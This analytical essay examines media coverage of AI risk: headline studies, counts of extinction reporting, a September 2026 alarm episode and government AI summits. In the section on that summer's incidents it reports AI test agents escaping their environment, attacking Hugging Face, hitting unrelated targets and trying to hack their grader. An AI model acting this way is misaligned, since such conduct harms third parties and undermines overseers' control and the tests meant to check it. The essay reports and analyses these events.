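Their main measure was an index of "AI anxiety", meaning the impression that AI is alien, opaque and independent of people. It combines nine features of a headline. Some have an obvious link to fear, such as a mention of machines escaping control. Others come from research on clickbait, so a headline also scores higher if it is easy to read or contains more pronouns. Even a headline that isn't frightening, such as "How AI can help you sleep", would gain points for these. The nine features are also only loosely related to one another,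 with a reliability of 0.587, when researchers usually hope for at least 0.7. The part of the index that concerns fear is a little inconsistent too. According to the text, a language model checked each headline for the four fears in Cave and Dihal's scheme, but the prompt listed discrimination, killing and theft in place of alienation.

The index rose by 11% overall after ChatGPT's release. It fell by 7% in the five national papers and rose by 61% in the five regional ones, and Sanguinetti and Palomo suggest that regional newsrooms were less prepared for the subject. But the regional rise may partly reflect a change in which papers the headlines came from. The growth rates they report imply about 100 regional headlines before ChatGPT, and 79 of those came from La Voz de Galicia, whose headlines were the least anxious of the ten papers. Afterwards La Voz supplied only about a third, so an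 average over all regional headlines would have risen even if every paper had kept the same tone. The index did rise at all five regional papers, but the four individual increases that Sanguinetti and Palomo give range from 16% to 59%, all below the group's 61%.

British coverage of generative AI in 2023 looks promotional or worried depending on which words one counts. Graves-Sandriman searched for lists of words in 240 newspaper and web articles that had "generative AI" or a close variant in the headline or opening, and checked each hit in context. Words such as "transform" and "breakthrough" appeared in 63.8% of the articles, and positive words were more common than negative ones. But the articles discussed concerns substantially more than benefits. The benefits tended to be vague, such as "opportunities", while the concerns were specific, mainly misinformation and a threat to human existence.

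Vicsek and colleagues found grandiose language in only a small number of articles, far below Graves-Sandriman's 63.8%. Some of the gap must come from ChatGPT, but the studies also used different measures. Graves-Sandriman counted single words, while Vicsek and colleagues' coders judged whether an article expressed extremely positive expectations. Only the word count would include a sentence like "AI could transform policing, and campaigners are alarmed."

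The share of AI articles that are negative also means little unless we know how negative the rest of the news is. Piper and Pearman had two language models judge the tone of their 8,924 articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024, and of 4,000 articles that the same search had returned but that weren't about AI. In North America, 33.1% of the AI articles were negative, compared with 40.8% of the others. Both shares were much lower in China, India and the Middle East, where 13–15% of the AI articles were negative. So North American reporters wrote more negatively than reporters in those regions about both AI and other subjects, but less negatively about AI than about the other subjects.

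The models also generated a moral for each story. In North America, articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely than the comparison articles to have a cautionary moral. Adjusting for their generally negative tone reduced the difference to 5.0 points, so some extra caution about AI in particular may remain. The comparison articles aren't a random sample of all news, though, because each had matched a search for AI.

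João Magalhães and Rik Smit did a qualitative study of AI coverage in The New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023, according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*. In all three newspapers they found what they call "open-ended technological inevitability", the idea that AI is coming whatever anyone does, but nobody knows where it will lead. The coverage shows governments, companies, experts and citizens struggling over the outcome, with journalists as characters in the story too. The researchers call this a "mediated technological drama". All three newspapers often compared AI with nuclear weapons and climate change.

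This finding counts against the charge that journalists simply hyped AI, but Magalhães still criticises them. He argues that they served the big technology companies by treating AI as inevitable, and that they should have given more space to people who want to resist it. He also concedes that the companies have the power to push AI into people's lives in ways that are hard to avoid. If so, a reporter who calls AI hard to avoid is partly reporting a fact. Counting can't settle how much space the resisters deserved, because that is a matter of editorial judgement.

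Pictures in AI news coverage are less alarming than their reputation suggests. For *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues analysed 818 images from AI articles in six German print titles in 2019 and 2022/23. They found that people, rather than robots, dominated the images.

### How much of the coverage concerns extinction

The largest count of AI risks in the news is *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025). They began with more than 1.2 million web addresses of English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024. After removing company blogs, unreliable outlets and articles they couldn't download, they had 42,853 articles from 27 countries. Using the language model GPT-4o, they identified negative effects of AI in 16,312 of these articles and sorted the effects into categories.

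Of these 16,312 articles reporting harm, 50.6% reported societal risks such as lost jobs and political deception, 32.9% reported legal risks such as privacy violations and discrimination, and 1.86% reported environmental damage. Existential risks, which in this codebook include loss of control as well as extinction, appeared in 7.24%. That is about 1,180 articles, or 2.8% of all the AI articles in the sample. Right-leaning outlets reported existential risks somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% versus 6.8%).

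The same three researchers then studied six countries with a different codebook. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) counts extinction under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", a category that accounts for 20.0% of the harm-reporting articles in the United States. That is nearly three times the 27-country study's figure for existential danger, but the category also includes other problems, such as complaints that ChatGPT's guardrails break easily. Left-leaning US outlets wrote more about such failures, while right-leaning outlets wrote more about the annihilation of humankind.

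GPT-4o matched the human coders much better with the seven broad categories of the six-country study (an average F1 of 0.90) than with the finer categories of the 27-country study (0.60). Broad categories probably make sorting easier, but these seven are too broad to show how much of the news is about extinction. Both samples leave out most articles behind paywalls, so they may represent free news sites better than the newspapers that Vicsek and colleagues read.

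AI risk makes up a small share of what a newspaper prints. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) reports that 7,787 of 387,051 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025, or 2%, contained at least one term for AI and at least one for risk. Even this may be too many, since an article can contain both terms without connecting them.

The Journal count ends in December 2025, and no other sample described here extends beyond 2024. None of them covers September 2026, when the danger of losing control of AI led the evening programmes. The 2.8% figure comes from a period when loss of control was still a minor theme in the news.

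### Testing the charge of hype

Hype means claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence available at the time, including claims about threats as well as promises. A critic who accepts a company's inflated claims in order to condemn them is also spreading hype, which some writers call criti-hype.

Scholars often define hype in other ways. Vicsek and colleagues require both grandiose language and a rise in media attention. They found little grandiose language in 2021–22, and attention was below its 2019 peak, so they concluded that the newspapers were in a phase of mild disillusionment. This definition makes hype easier to count because nobody has to decide whether the claims are true. For the same reason, it can't show that a newspaper exaggerated. A newspaper that described a real revolution in glowing terms while coverage was growing would meet both conditions.

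*Technological hype and AI in journalism* describes a popular model, the consultancy Gartner's Hype Cycle, in which expectations climb to a peak, collapse when products disappoint, and then gradually recover. AI coverage hasn't followed that path. In the three newspapers Vicsek and colleagues studied, it peaked in 2019, dipped, and then surged in 2023 after ChatGPT's release.

To show that a claim was hype, a critic needs evidence from the time. The New York Times had such evidence in 2021 when it wrote about Watson, IBM's AI system, that "the grand visions of the past are gone", because the product had fallen short of promises IBM had made years earlier. In The Washington Post in 2022, Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, and Margaret Mitchell similarly accused corporations of misleading the public about what their products were. Better products in 2026 don't refute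 that accusation, because it was about the products of 2022.

Forecasts are harder to judge, especially without a number and a date to score them against. A 2021 article in The New York Times included the prediction that AI would "transform all realms of human experience". That prediction has neither, so nobody can test it or the claim that it is hype.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) and found that most had been too low. The forecasts of the general public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at prediction, missed by the most. AI experts' forecasts were closer but also too low. The superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they reached $100 billion in July. Even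 Todd, whose forecasts were more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

A correct forecast can still have been hype if it was a lucky guess or an unsupported sales pitch. But people who call a forecast hype usually also mean that it won't come true, and later events can prove them wrong. Todd's results also cast some doubt on the charge that such forecasts lacked support. When careful forecasters with no product to sell nearly all miss in the same direction, they have probably been reading the available evidence too cautiously, and so have the critics who used their forecasts as the sober standard.

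Company leaders were the exception in Todd's scoring. Their forecasts had been slightly too optimistic, which gives some support to the suspicion that they exaggerate. They and their employees are also the people reporters quote most, and someone from a company appeared in 155 of Vicsek and colleagues' 208 articles. Heavily discounting what executives said about the next 18 months would have seemed sensible, but a reporter who did so would probably have been less accurate than one who simply wrote it down. This applies to forecasts of how capable the systems would become and how much money they would make. It doesn't cover the promises, made by many of the same executives, that AI would cure diseases or make work more pleasant.

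## September 2026: was it a moral panic?

On 8 September 2026, a researcher resigned from an AI company and posted his reasons online. Six days later, the danger of losing control of AI led the US evening news, and the president was calling it a hoax. Critics on the right and left described the coverage as a panic, while others thought the press had been slow to notice a real danger. Most outlets had the same facts but stressed different ones and sometimes got them wrong.

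### The incidents of the summer

The story began in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks on a computer without a person directing each step. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes these agents as a swarm whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. Nobody was hurt, and Amodei concedes that the economic damage was minimal.

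About a week later, Anthropic announced that its own models had also gained access to real computer systems during tests. The Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that both companies' models had "broken out of testing environments". That wording would lead readers to imagine an escape, which fits OpenAI's agents better than Anthropic's. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the testers had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake by the testers had connected them to the internet. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

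### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X on 8 September that he was resigning from Anthropic and leaving the industry. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. As Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon's complaint was that the companies' safety work couldn't withstand the pressure to race, not that it was fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making such decisions alone.

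Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, and said the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". This was arguably bigger news than the resignation, because unhappy employees often criticise a company as they leave, but the person in charge of solving a problem seldom says publicly that his employer isn't clearly on track to solve it.

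The Associated Press wrote that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Axios reported 115 million views on the evening of 9 September, and *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026) reported 150 million the next afternoon. One person can account for several views, so the number of people was probably lower. Forlini, who covers AI for Fortune, thought this might be the first AI warning to become truly mainstream. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her followers to take it seriously, and an arts reporter in Forlini's group chat asked what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse".

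Outlets gave different impressions of how much Coxon could know. He wrote that he had spent three years on research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Associated Press repeated this. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, an interview with Coxon for Axios, reported that he had been at Anthropic for just four months of that time. Fortune's headline on the Associated Press report wrongly placed all three years at one company, saying he was alarmed by what he saw "in 3 years of working at the lab". MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), another Associated Press report on the resignation, avoided this error in its headline.

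"Three years" makes Coxon sound like an experienced insider, while "four months" makes him sound like a newcomer who took fright. The three years are relevant to his claims about how fast AI is improving, but only the four months bear directly on how Anthropic treats safety. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that the race would make it cut corners later.

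The headline on Mills's interview nevertheless called Coxon a "whistleblower", a word that normally means someone who has exposed wrongdoing. It also said he "gave up his equity". Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his equity there vested, and he still had equity in OpenAI.

Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, a left-leaning opinion piece, introduced Coxon as having worked at Anthropic "for all of four months" without mentioning his time at OpenAI. Bode also wrote that Coxon expected software to gain "full human-level awareness" and that Hubinger expected it to become sentient. Neither claim appears in the posts that news reports quoted. Coxon warned of systems that could "hack anything" and acquire power and resources. A system wouldn't need awareness to do this, just as a chess program can beat people without being aware of anything. Much of Bode's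 article therefore refutes a claim that Coxon and Hubinger don't seem to have made.

### The calls for a slowdown

On 11 September, Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026) summarised a Bloomberg report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told his staff the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading labs. Dario Amodei published his essay the next day, a Saturday. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the timing of the statements that followed.

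| US Eastern time | Who | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Companies must slow the pace at which they improve AI |
| About 11 a.m. | Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" |
| 12.30 p.m. | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" |
| 7 p.m. | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction is correct, but "the details need working through" |

Berkowitz described this as the four biggest labs endorsing slower development. Many later reports named only Amodei, Altman and Musk. Hassabis spoke last and most cautiously, which may be why they left him out.

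Only Amodei's statement came with a plan. The first step is for each company to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so they can check its safety practices. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes that difficult. The third is coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as possible. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He also said a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers.

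The headlines varied in strength. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) was mild, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) used the executives' own word. Berkowitz's *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (2026) was stronger. "Slowdown" is fair, but "immediate" overstates the plan. The only step Anthropic committed to taking immediately was letting in the evaluators, and the limits on progress depended on other companies agreeing.

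Several outlets picked out the essay's most frightening sentence. The summary of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* said that swarms of rogue agents could take over the internet "in as little as six months". Amodei had written 6 to 12 months, and he was worried about a swarm as misaligned as OpenAI's but much more capable. He mentioned hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which would be a disaster but far short of extinction. He expected the damage to grow if AI became more powerful without better safeguards.

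### The newscasts and the "hoax" posts

On Monday 14 September, Savannah Guthrie opened NBC's *Today* with the words "Doomsday warning!" and said AI's leading developers were calling for a slowdown because humanity was at risk. Her guest, Josh Tyrangiel of The Atlantic, was asked how worried people should be. He answered "extremely worried" and described the attack on Hugging Face.

In posts the same day, President Trump dismissed the idea that AI would take over the world as a hoax, called himself "the Hoax Buster" and compared the warnings to those about climate change. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Trump also phoned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was being interviewed on stage, and the two agreed that there was too much alarmism.

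Even the wire agencies, which try to write neutrally, gave different reasons for that day's fall in share prices. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press report, attributed it to the prospect of a slower AI build-out, which could reduce demand for chips and construction materials. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), a report by the French agency AFP, attributed it to growing alarm about AI. AFP's version suggests that investors feared AI itself rather than lost sales from a slower build-out. AFP also captioned a photograph of Amodei with the words "a rare warning", although he has warned about AI so often that critics call him a doomer.

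That evening, David Muir began ABC's *World News Tonight* with Trump rejecting "new and dire warnings about AI" even as three rival companies agreed to slow down. Muir attributed the 10% estimate to a former AI researcher, but it came from Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic. The mistake made the estimate sound like criticism from a departing employee and hid the more newsworthy fact that a current senior employee had said it.

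In *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, an opinion piece for the conservative site NewsBusters, Bonilla (2026) called AI the evening's "consensus top story", accused ABC and NBC of echoing "hysterical fears" and praised CBS for letting viewers decide for themselves. Four days later Tim Graham, who has long worked for the organisation that publishes NewsBusters, made a similar complaint in the Fox News opinion column *BROADCAST BIAS* (2026), objecting that the networks were reporting "forecasts, not facts". The extinction estimate was a forecast, but rival executives had in fact asked for a slowdown and the president had rejected it, and both would have been news even if the danger were imaginary.

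PBS also treated the president's reaction as the news, titling its segment that evening *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls to rein in* (2026).

### The partisan split

*I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) argued that Trump was making a long and complicated debate partisan by using the language of hoaxes and traitors he had used about other subjects. Some conservative outlets had covered the warnings differently before his posts. On 11 September, Fox's media critic Howard Kurtz discussed them on a podcast, and its introduction, *Fear of an AI Apocalypse Escalates with Dire Warnings from Tech World* (Brothers, 2026), did not suggest a hoax. The next day, The American Conservative reported Amodei's essay under a similarly plain headline, *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026). By 18 September, Fox was running Graham's column about panic.

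These are a podcast, a news item and an opinion column by three different people, so they are weak evidence that Trump changed the coverage. Some of his allies had also been sceptical before he posted. David Sacks, an investor who has advised him on AI, wrote on the night of 12 September that if the companies didn't slow down voluntarily, their statements would prove to be a bid for "regulatory capture" (rules that protect the firms they are supposed to restrain) or "an election-season psyop".

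Left-leaning critics complained about panic too. Bode wanted more coverage of corruption and deregulation, and *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (Bode, 2026) blamed the technology industry for persuading reporters to "hyperventilate". Bonilla also thought the alarm served the industry, by helping it capture its regulators. Trump argued almost the opposite when he asked why any industry's leaders would want rules that would bankrupt them. The two arguments are hard to reconcile, because the same rules are unlikely to both enrich the companies and ruin them.

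### Applying the five criteria

Axios news reports also used the word "panic", but sociologists mean something more specific by a moral panic. *Moral Panic Analysis* (Critcher, 2008) distinguishes a British model from an American one. The British model is Stanley Cohen's, and its standard example is the alarm about mugging in the 1970s. The American model, from Goode and Ben-Yehuda's *Moral Panics*, has five criteria, and its example is the campaign about missing children in the 1980s. Both models involve "folk devils", the people whom a society blames for the threat.

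| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Concern | People worry more than before about what some group is doing |
| Hostility | They become more hostile to that group |
| Consensus | They widely agree that the threat is real and serious |
| Disproportion | They worry more than a realistic view of the threat would justify |
| Volatility | The alarm starts suddenly and may end just as suddenly |

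Concern clearly rose among journalists and politicians. Some members of Congress begged the Speaker to keep the House in session so that they could act. It is harder to tell whether the public became more worried. Coxon's post appeared on screens 150 million times, but some of the people who saw it must have found it funny. Only polls that asked the same question before and after could measure a change.

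The hostility criterion fits this episode badly. The obvious folk devils are the AI companies, which Coxon accused of acting irresponsibly, but within four days their leaders were endorsing a call to slow down. Much of the harshest language targeted the people raising the alarm. Trump called opponents of AI "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers", and Sacks has described a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

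It's also unclear whether the threat was a moral one. A reference article by EBSCO doesn't count the fear that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a moral panic, on the grounds that the attacks didn't threaten a specific social value. By that standard, fear of an AI that kills everyone isn't a moral panic either, however exaggerated. The standard seems to me too strict to settle the question, because Coxon's accusation that companies were gambling with other people's lives was a moral one.

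The reaction only partly met the criterion of consensus, which Garland's *On the Concept of Moral Panic* summarises as a reaction that is "broad and unified". For two days it came close, with rival executives and politicians from both parties demanding action. But Sacks had dissented within hours of the first statements, and on Monday so did the head of the main AI chipmaker and the president, who called the threat a hoax.

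As for volatility, the alarm grew fast, although AFP noted that worries had been mounting for weeks, since OpenAI reported the attack on Hugging Face. It didn't fade quickly. On 22 September, Linehan (2026) complained in an Irish Times column, *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, that the coverage left readers short of answers, and Bode was still attacking the coverage two days later. In late November, the heads of the AI companies were arguing in public about how much power to give machines. This persistence doesn't rule out a moral panic, because Goode and Ben-Yehuda say only that a panic may subside quickly.

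### Why the coverage can't settle disproportion

Disproportion is the most important criterion, because it separates a moral panic from justified alarm. Judging it means comparing the worry with the threat, and the coverage shows only the worry. If a newspaper prints "Dam could burst" on its front page every day for a week, readers can't tell from the front pages alone whether the dam is cracked and the alarm is justified.

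How much coverage the risk of extinction deserves depends on its probability. About 8 billion people are alive, so the expected number of deaths is 8 billion multiplied by that probability. At Hubinger's 10% over a decade, that is 800 million. At 0.1% it is 8 million, somewhat fewer than die on the world's roads in ten years. At one in ten million it is 800. A week of lead stories looks like too little for 800 million expected deaths and far too much for 800. Two people could therefore agree about everything Guthrie and Muir said and still disagree about whether it was a panic, because they estimate the risk differently.

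*Grounding and Defending the Sociology of Moral Panic* recommends studying the actual conditions as well as people's claims about them. Many researchers distrust the term "moral panic" because others skip this step. Hier describes the objection that calling a fear a moral panic implies that it is irrational. In September 2026, most people who used the word "panic" had already decided that the risk was tiny, so the word expressed their conclusion and added no evidence for it.

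Some of the coverage was exaggerated. Goode, who defends the concept of moral panic with the example of the LSD scare, lists signs such as stereotyping, sensational anecdotes and bogus claims. A fact-checker can look for those without estimating any risk. The errors here were mostly small. They included a wrong length of service, a quotation attributed to the wrong man, and a range reduced to its lower end. Correcting them all would not have changed the central facts. The language was more sensational than the facts, and even Coxon told Mills that "the word doom is kind of silly".

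The passing of time will not easily settle the question either. If the risk of human extinction over ten years is 10%, there is a 90% chance that humanity survives and the warnings look foolish. People might also prevent a disaster by heeding the warnings. Computers mostly kept working on 1 January 2000, and people still argue about whether the alarm over the "millennium bug" was excessive or the repairs had worked.

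### Panic or overdue attention?

The best evidence of panic is the timing. Attention peaked after a post that contained no new evidence. If it had followed the evidence, it would have peaked in July, when the agents attacked Hugging Face. In a piece that Fortune labelled commentary, Forlini complained that Coxon offered no documents, no specific examples of negligence and no proposal for what to do, and was therefore more likely to cause anxiety than change. The public seems to have been reacting to other people's fear, since it ignored the incident and then was frightened by a resignation.

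Critics also doubted that insiders were good judges of the danger. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, an opinion piece in The New World, Ball (2026) argued that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong and that their jobs make them less reliable. Benjamin Todd's finding that AI experts had mostly underestimated revenue and test scores counts against Ball's general claim. But people who can predict how capable AI will be next year may still have no idea whether it will turn against humans.

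People who thought the attention was overdue can explain the timing differently. News stories often need a person and a conflict, and a technical report about a swarm of agents has neither. The public may have learned only after Coxon's post what specialists had known since July. In the large study of AI coverage up to late 2024, only about 3% of articles mentioned an existential risk, so even a big rise could have been a correction. The week also produced some new information. Hubinger admitted that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence, and Amodei reported that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI.

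In a Bloomberg opinion column, *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, Olson (2026) argued that the warning should have gone further. Amodei acknowledges that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that disaster is likely, because not understanding a model also means not knowing whether it is dangerous.

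Much of the disagreement is about how representative the July attack was of what AI agents will do. Amodei's argument has three premises: a swarm of agents did serious things that nobody had asked for, agents are quickly becoming more capable, and more capable agents could be just as misaligned. The first is documented, and AI's progress during 2026 strongly supports the second. The third is open to dispute. Both companies paused some of their evaluations after the incidents while they added monitoring and guardrails, and a sceptic can reasonably expect such fixes to keep up with the agents' growing capabilities. Amodei wanted a slower pace because he doubted they would.

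## How government AI summits are reported

Fifteen days after calling the danger from AI a hoax, President Trump had lunch with the heads of the largest AI companies and announced that they had signed an agreement to control that danger. Governments had been holding large meetings on AI since November 2023, and reporters had covered all of them. The meetings show a good deal about whether host governments, companies, campaigners or editors decide which AI risks become news. A host government chooses the date, the guests and the name, and can usually get AI onto the front page, but it has much less control over what the headline is about, especially if two guests disagree.

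### Agenda-setting

Agenda-setting is the media's influence on which issues people think are important, as distinct from what they think about those issues. In the classic study, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw (1972) asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, about the main issues of the 1968 presidential campaign, and measured how much attention the voters' news sources gave to each issue. The voters' ranking of the issues and the ranking by news coverage had a correlation of about 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match.

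The study covered only a handful of issues, and editors could have been following voters' interests instead of shaping them. Shanto Iyengar and colleagues (1982) ran an experiment to test the direction of the effect. They had residents of New Haven watch newscasts over several days, and secretly added stories about weaknesses in US defences to some of the newscasts. The people who saw those stories came to rate defence as a more important problem.

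If a week of front pages about AI moves it up people's list of national problems, that is agenda-setting. If the same front pages lead readers to think that the problem is reckless companies and the remedy is a law, that is framing. Choosing to write about extinction instead of biased algorithms is framing if AI counts as a single issue, but agenda-setting if the two risks count as separate issues. Treating them as separate suits the summits better, because disputes about the summits have mostly been over which risks deserve any attention.

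Researchers don't seem to have published a content analysis of news coverage of any of these five meetings. The large counts of AI news that end in 2024 cover the months when the first two took place, but they don't count summit reports separately. Individual news reports can show what some outlets led with, but not what most did.

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Britain held the AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Its stated purpose was to consider the risks of "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and how countries could reduce those risks together. Twenty-eight countries, including the US and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". On the second day, several companies agreed to let governments test their models before release.

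AI companies and campaigners brought the risk of extinction onto the summit's programme. In May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint statement mentioned "existential threats". The Guardian reported that this was a first for the British government. Days later, the same three executives signed a one-sentence warning about extinction organised by the Center for AI Safety, a campaign group. In a speech the week before the summit, Sunak said that humanity might lose control of AI completely, but he called this extremely unlikely and told people not to lose sleep over it.

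On the first day of the Bletchley summit, Reuters led with China agreeing to work with the US and the EU on managing the risks of AI. After the second day, many outlets led with Elon Musk, who told Sunak in a public interview that there would come a point when "no job is needed".

More than 100 trade unions, charities and academics called the summit a "missed opportunity" in an open letter, complaining that the organisers had shut out the workers and communities AI affected most. Kamala Harris, the US vice-president, made a similar point in London on the opening day, arguing that a pensioner who loses health cover because of a faulty algorithm faces an existential threat too. Reporters who had come to write about frontier models had to cover her argument because she was a head of delegation, while the letter's signatories had to compete for coverage.

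The AI Seoul Summit, which South Korea and Britain hosted on 21 and 22 May 2024, was smaller and held partly by video. Its official aims were safety, innovation and inclusivity. Sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, promised to publish plans defining the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Ten countries and the EU signed a declaration, and several governments agreed to link their new AI safety institutes.

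News agencies led with the companies' promise, which competed for coverage that week with an accusation by the actor Scarlett Johansson that OpenAI had given ChatGPT a voice eerily like hers. Researchers also used the summit to get their own warning into the news, which would have been harder in an ordinary week. The day before the summit opened, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 others published an article in Science arguing that governments were not preparing for extreme risks.

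### Paris and New Delhi

France and India chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Its five themes were AI in the public interest, work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance, so safety had become part of a single theme. About 60 countries and international bodies signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI.

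The US vice-president, JD Vance, took many of the headlines. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", he told the other leaders, and he warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry. The BBC led with the refusal of the US and Britain to sign the summit's statement. That was accurate, but it could suggest that they had refused for the same reason. Britain complained that the text didn't deal properly with national security, while Vance wanted less talk of danger altogether.

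The Associated Press reported the speech as part of a three-way rift between a hands-off United States, a regulating Europe and a China that subsidises its industry. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long weekly newsletter on AI, followed the meeting from outside and wrote *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit* (2025). He thought the earlier summits had been among the most promising attempts at international cooperation on safety, and that Paris had coordinated governments against it. He also checked on the safety plans that companies had promised in Seoul, which were due by the Paris meeting. A newsletter can follow a deadline like that for nine months, while a story about a speech has little room for it. But Mowshowitz judged the summit almost entirely by what it did for safety, and the Associated Press gave a better sense of why so many other governments were content with the statement.

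Critics of the Bletchley summit had called it a "missed opportunity" for neglecting present harms. Dario Amodei used the same words about the Paris summit because he thought it had neglected how fast AI was advancing and the security risks that came with that.

India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first of the series in a developing country. The official themes were "people, planet and progress", and the hosts wanted to discuss what AI could do for poorer countries. More than 80 countries, including the US and China, endorsed a non-binding declaration calling for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI. AI companies, which had promised limits on dangerous models at the earlier Seoul summit, promised this time to publish data on how people use their models and to test them in more languages.

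Reporters often wrote about livelier subjects. One was an Indian university that had to leave the exhibition after a staff member presented a Chinese-made robot dog as the university's own. Another was a photograph of the executives raising their joined hands beside Prime Minister Narendra Modi, in which Amodei and Sam Altman declined to hold each other's hands. Their companies' rivalry is a real part of the safety debate, but the photograph did not show what either company proposed to do for Indian farmers or patients, the subject the host had chosen.

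### The White House lunch

Only one government took part in the White House meeting of 29 September 2026. The official video is titled "Meeting and Luncheon on Super Intelligence", according to the photo credit in *After AI lunch, Trump backs self-regulation and plans to rename AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). Fox Business's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) called it a "White House summit". That name is easy to confuse with that of an earlier event, the "White House AI Summit" of 23 July 2025, mentioned in a photo caption in VOA's *Trump Advances US Leadership in AI*.

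OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a page of text called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, set out the terms for readers of a trade magazine on computer security. Companies that train and release frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and that keep it from hacking into other systems.
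2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that putting the measures into law might eventually make sense. For now the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves.

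News agencies covered the same event but led with different parts of it. The Associated Press took its headline, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), from a speech Trump gave before the lunch. It added the accord at the top as breaking news, noting that details were not yet available. AFP's report, published in The New Indian Express as *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026), led with self-regulation. Reuters' report, published in The Straits Times as *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), gave equal prominence to the pact and to data centres, which many Americans don't want near their homes. Compton led with the new name for AI.

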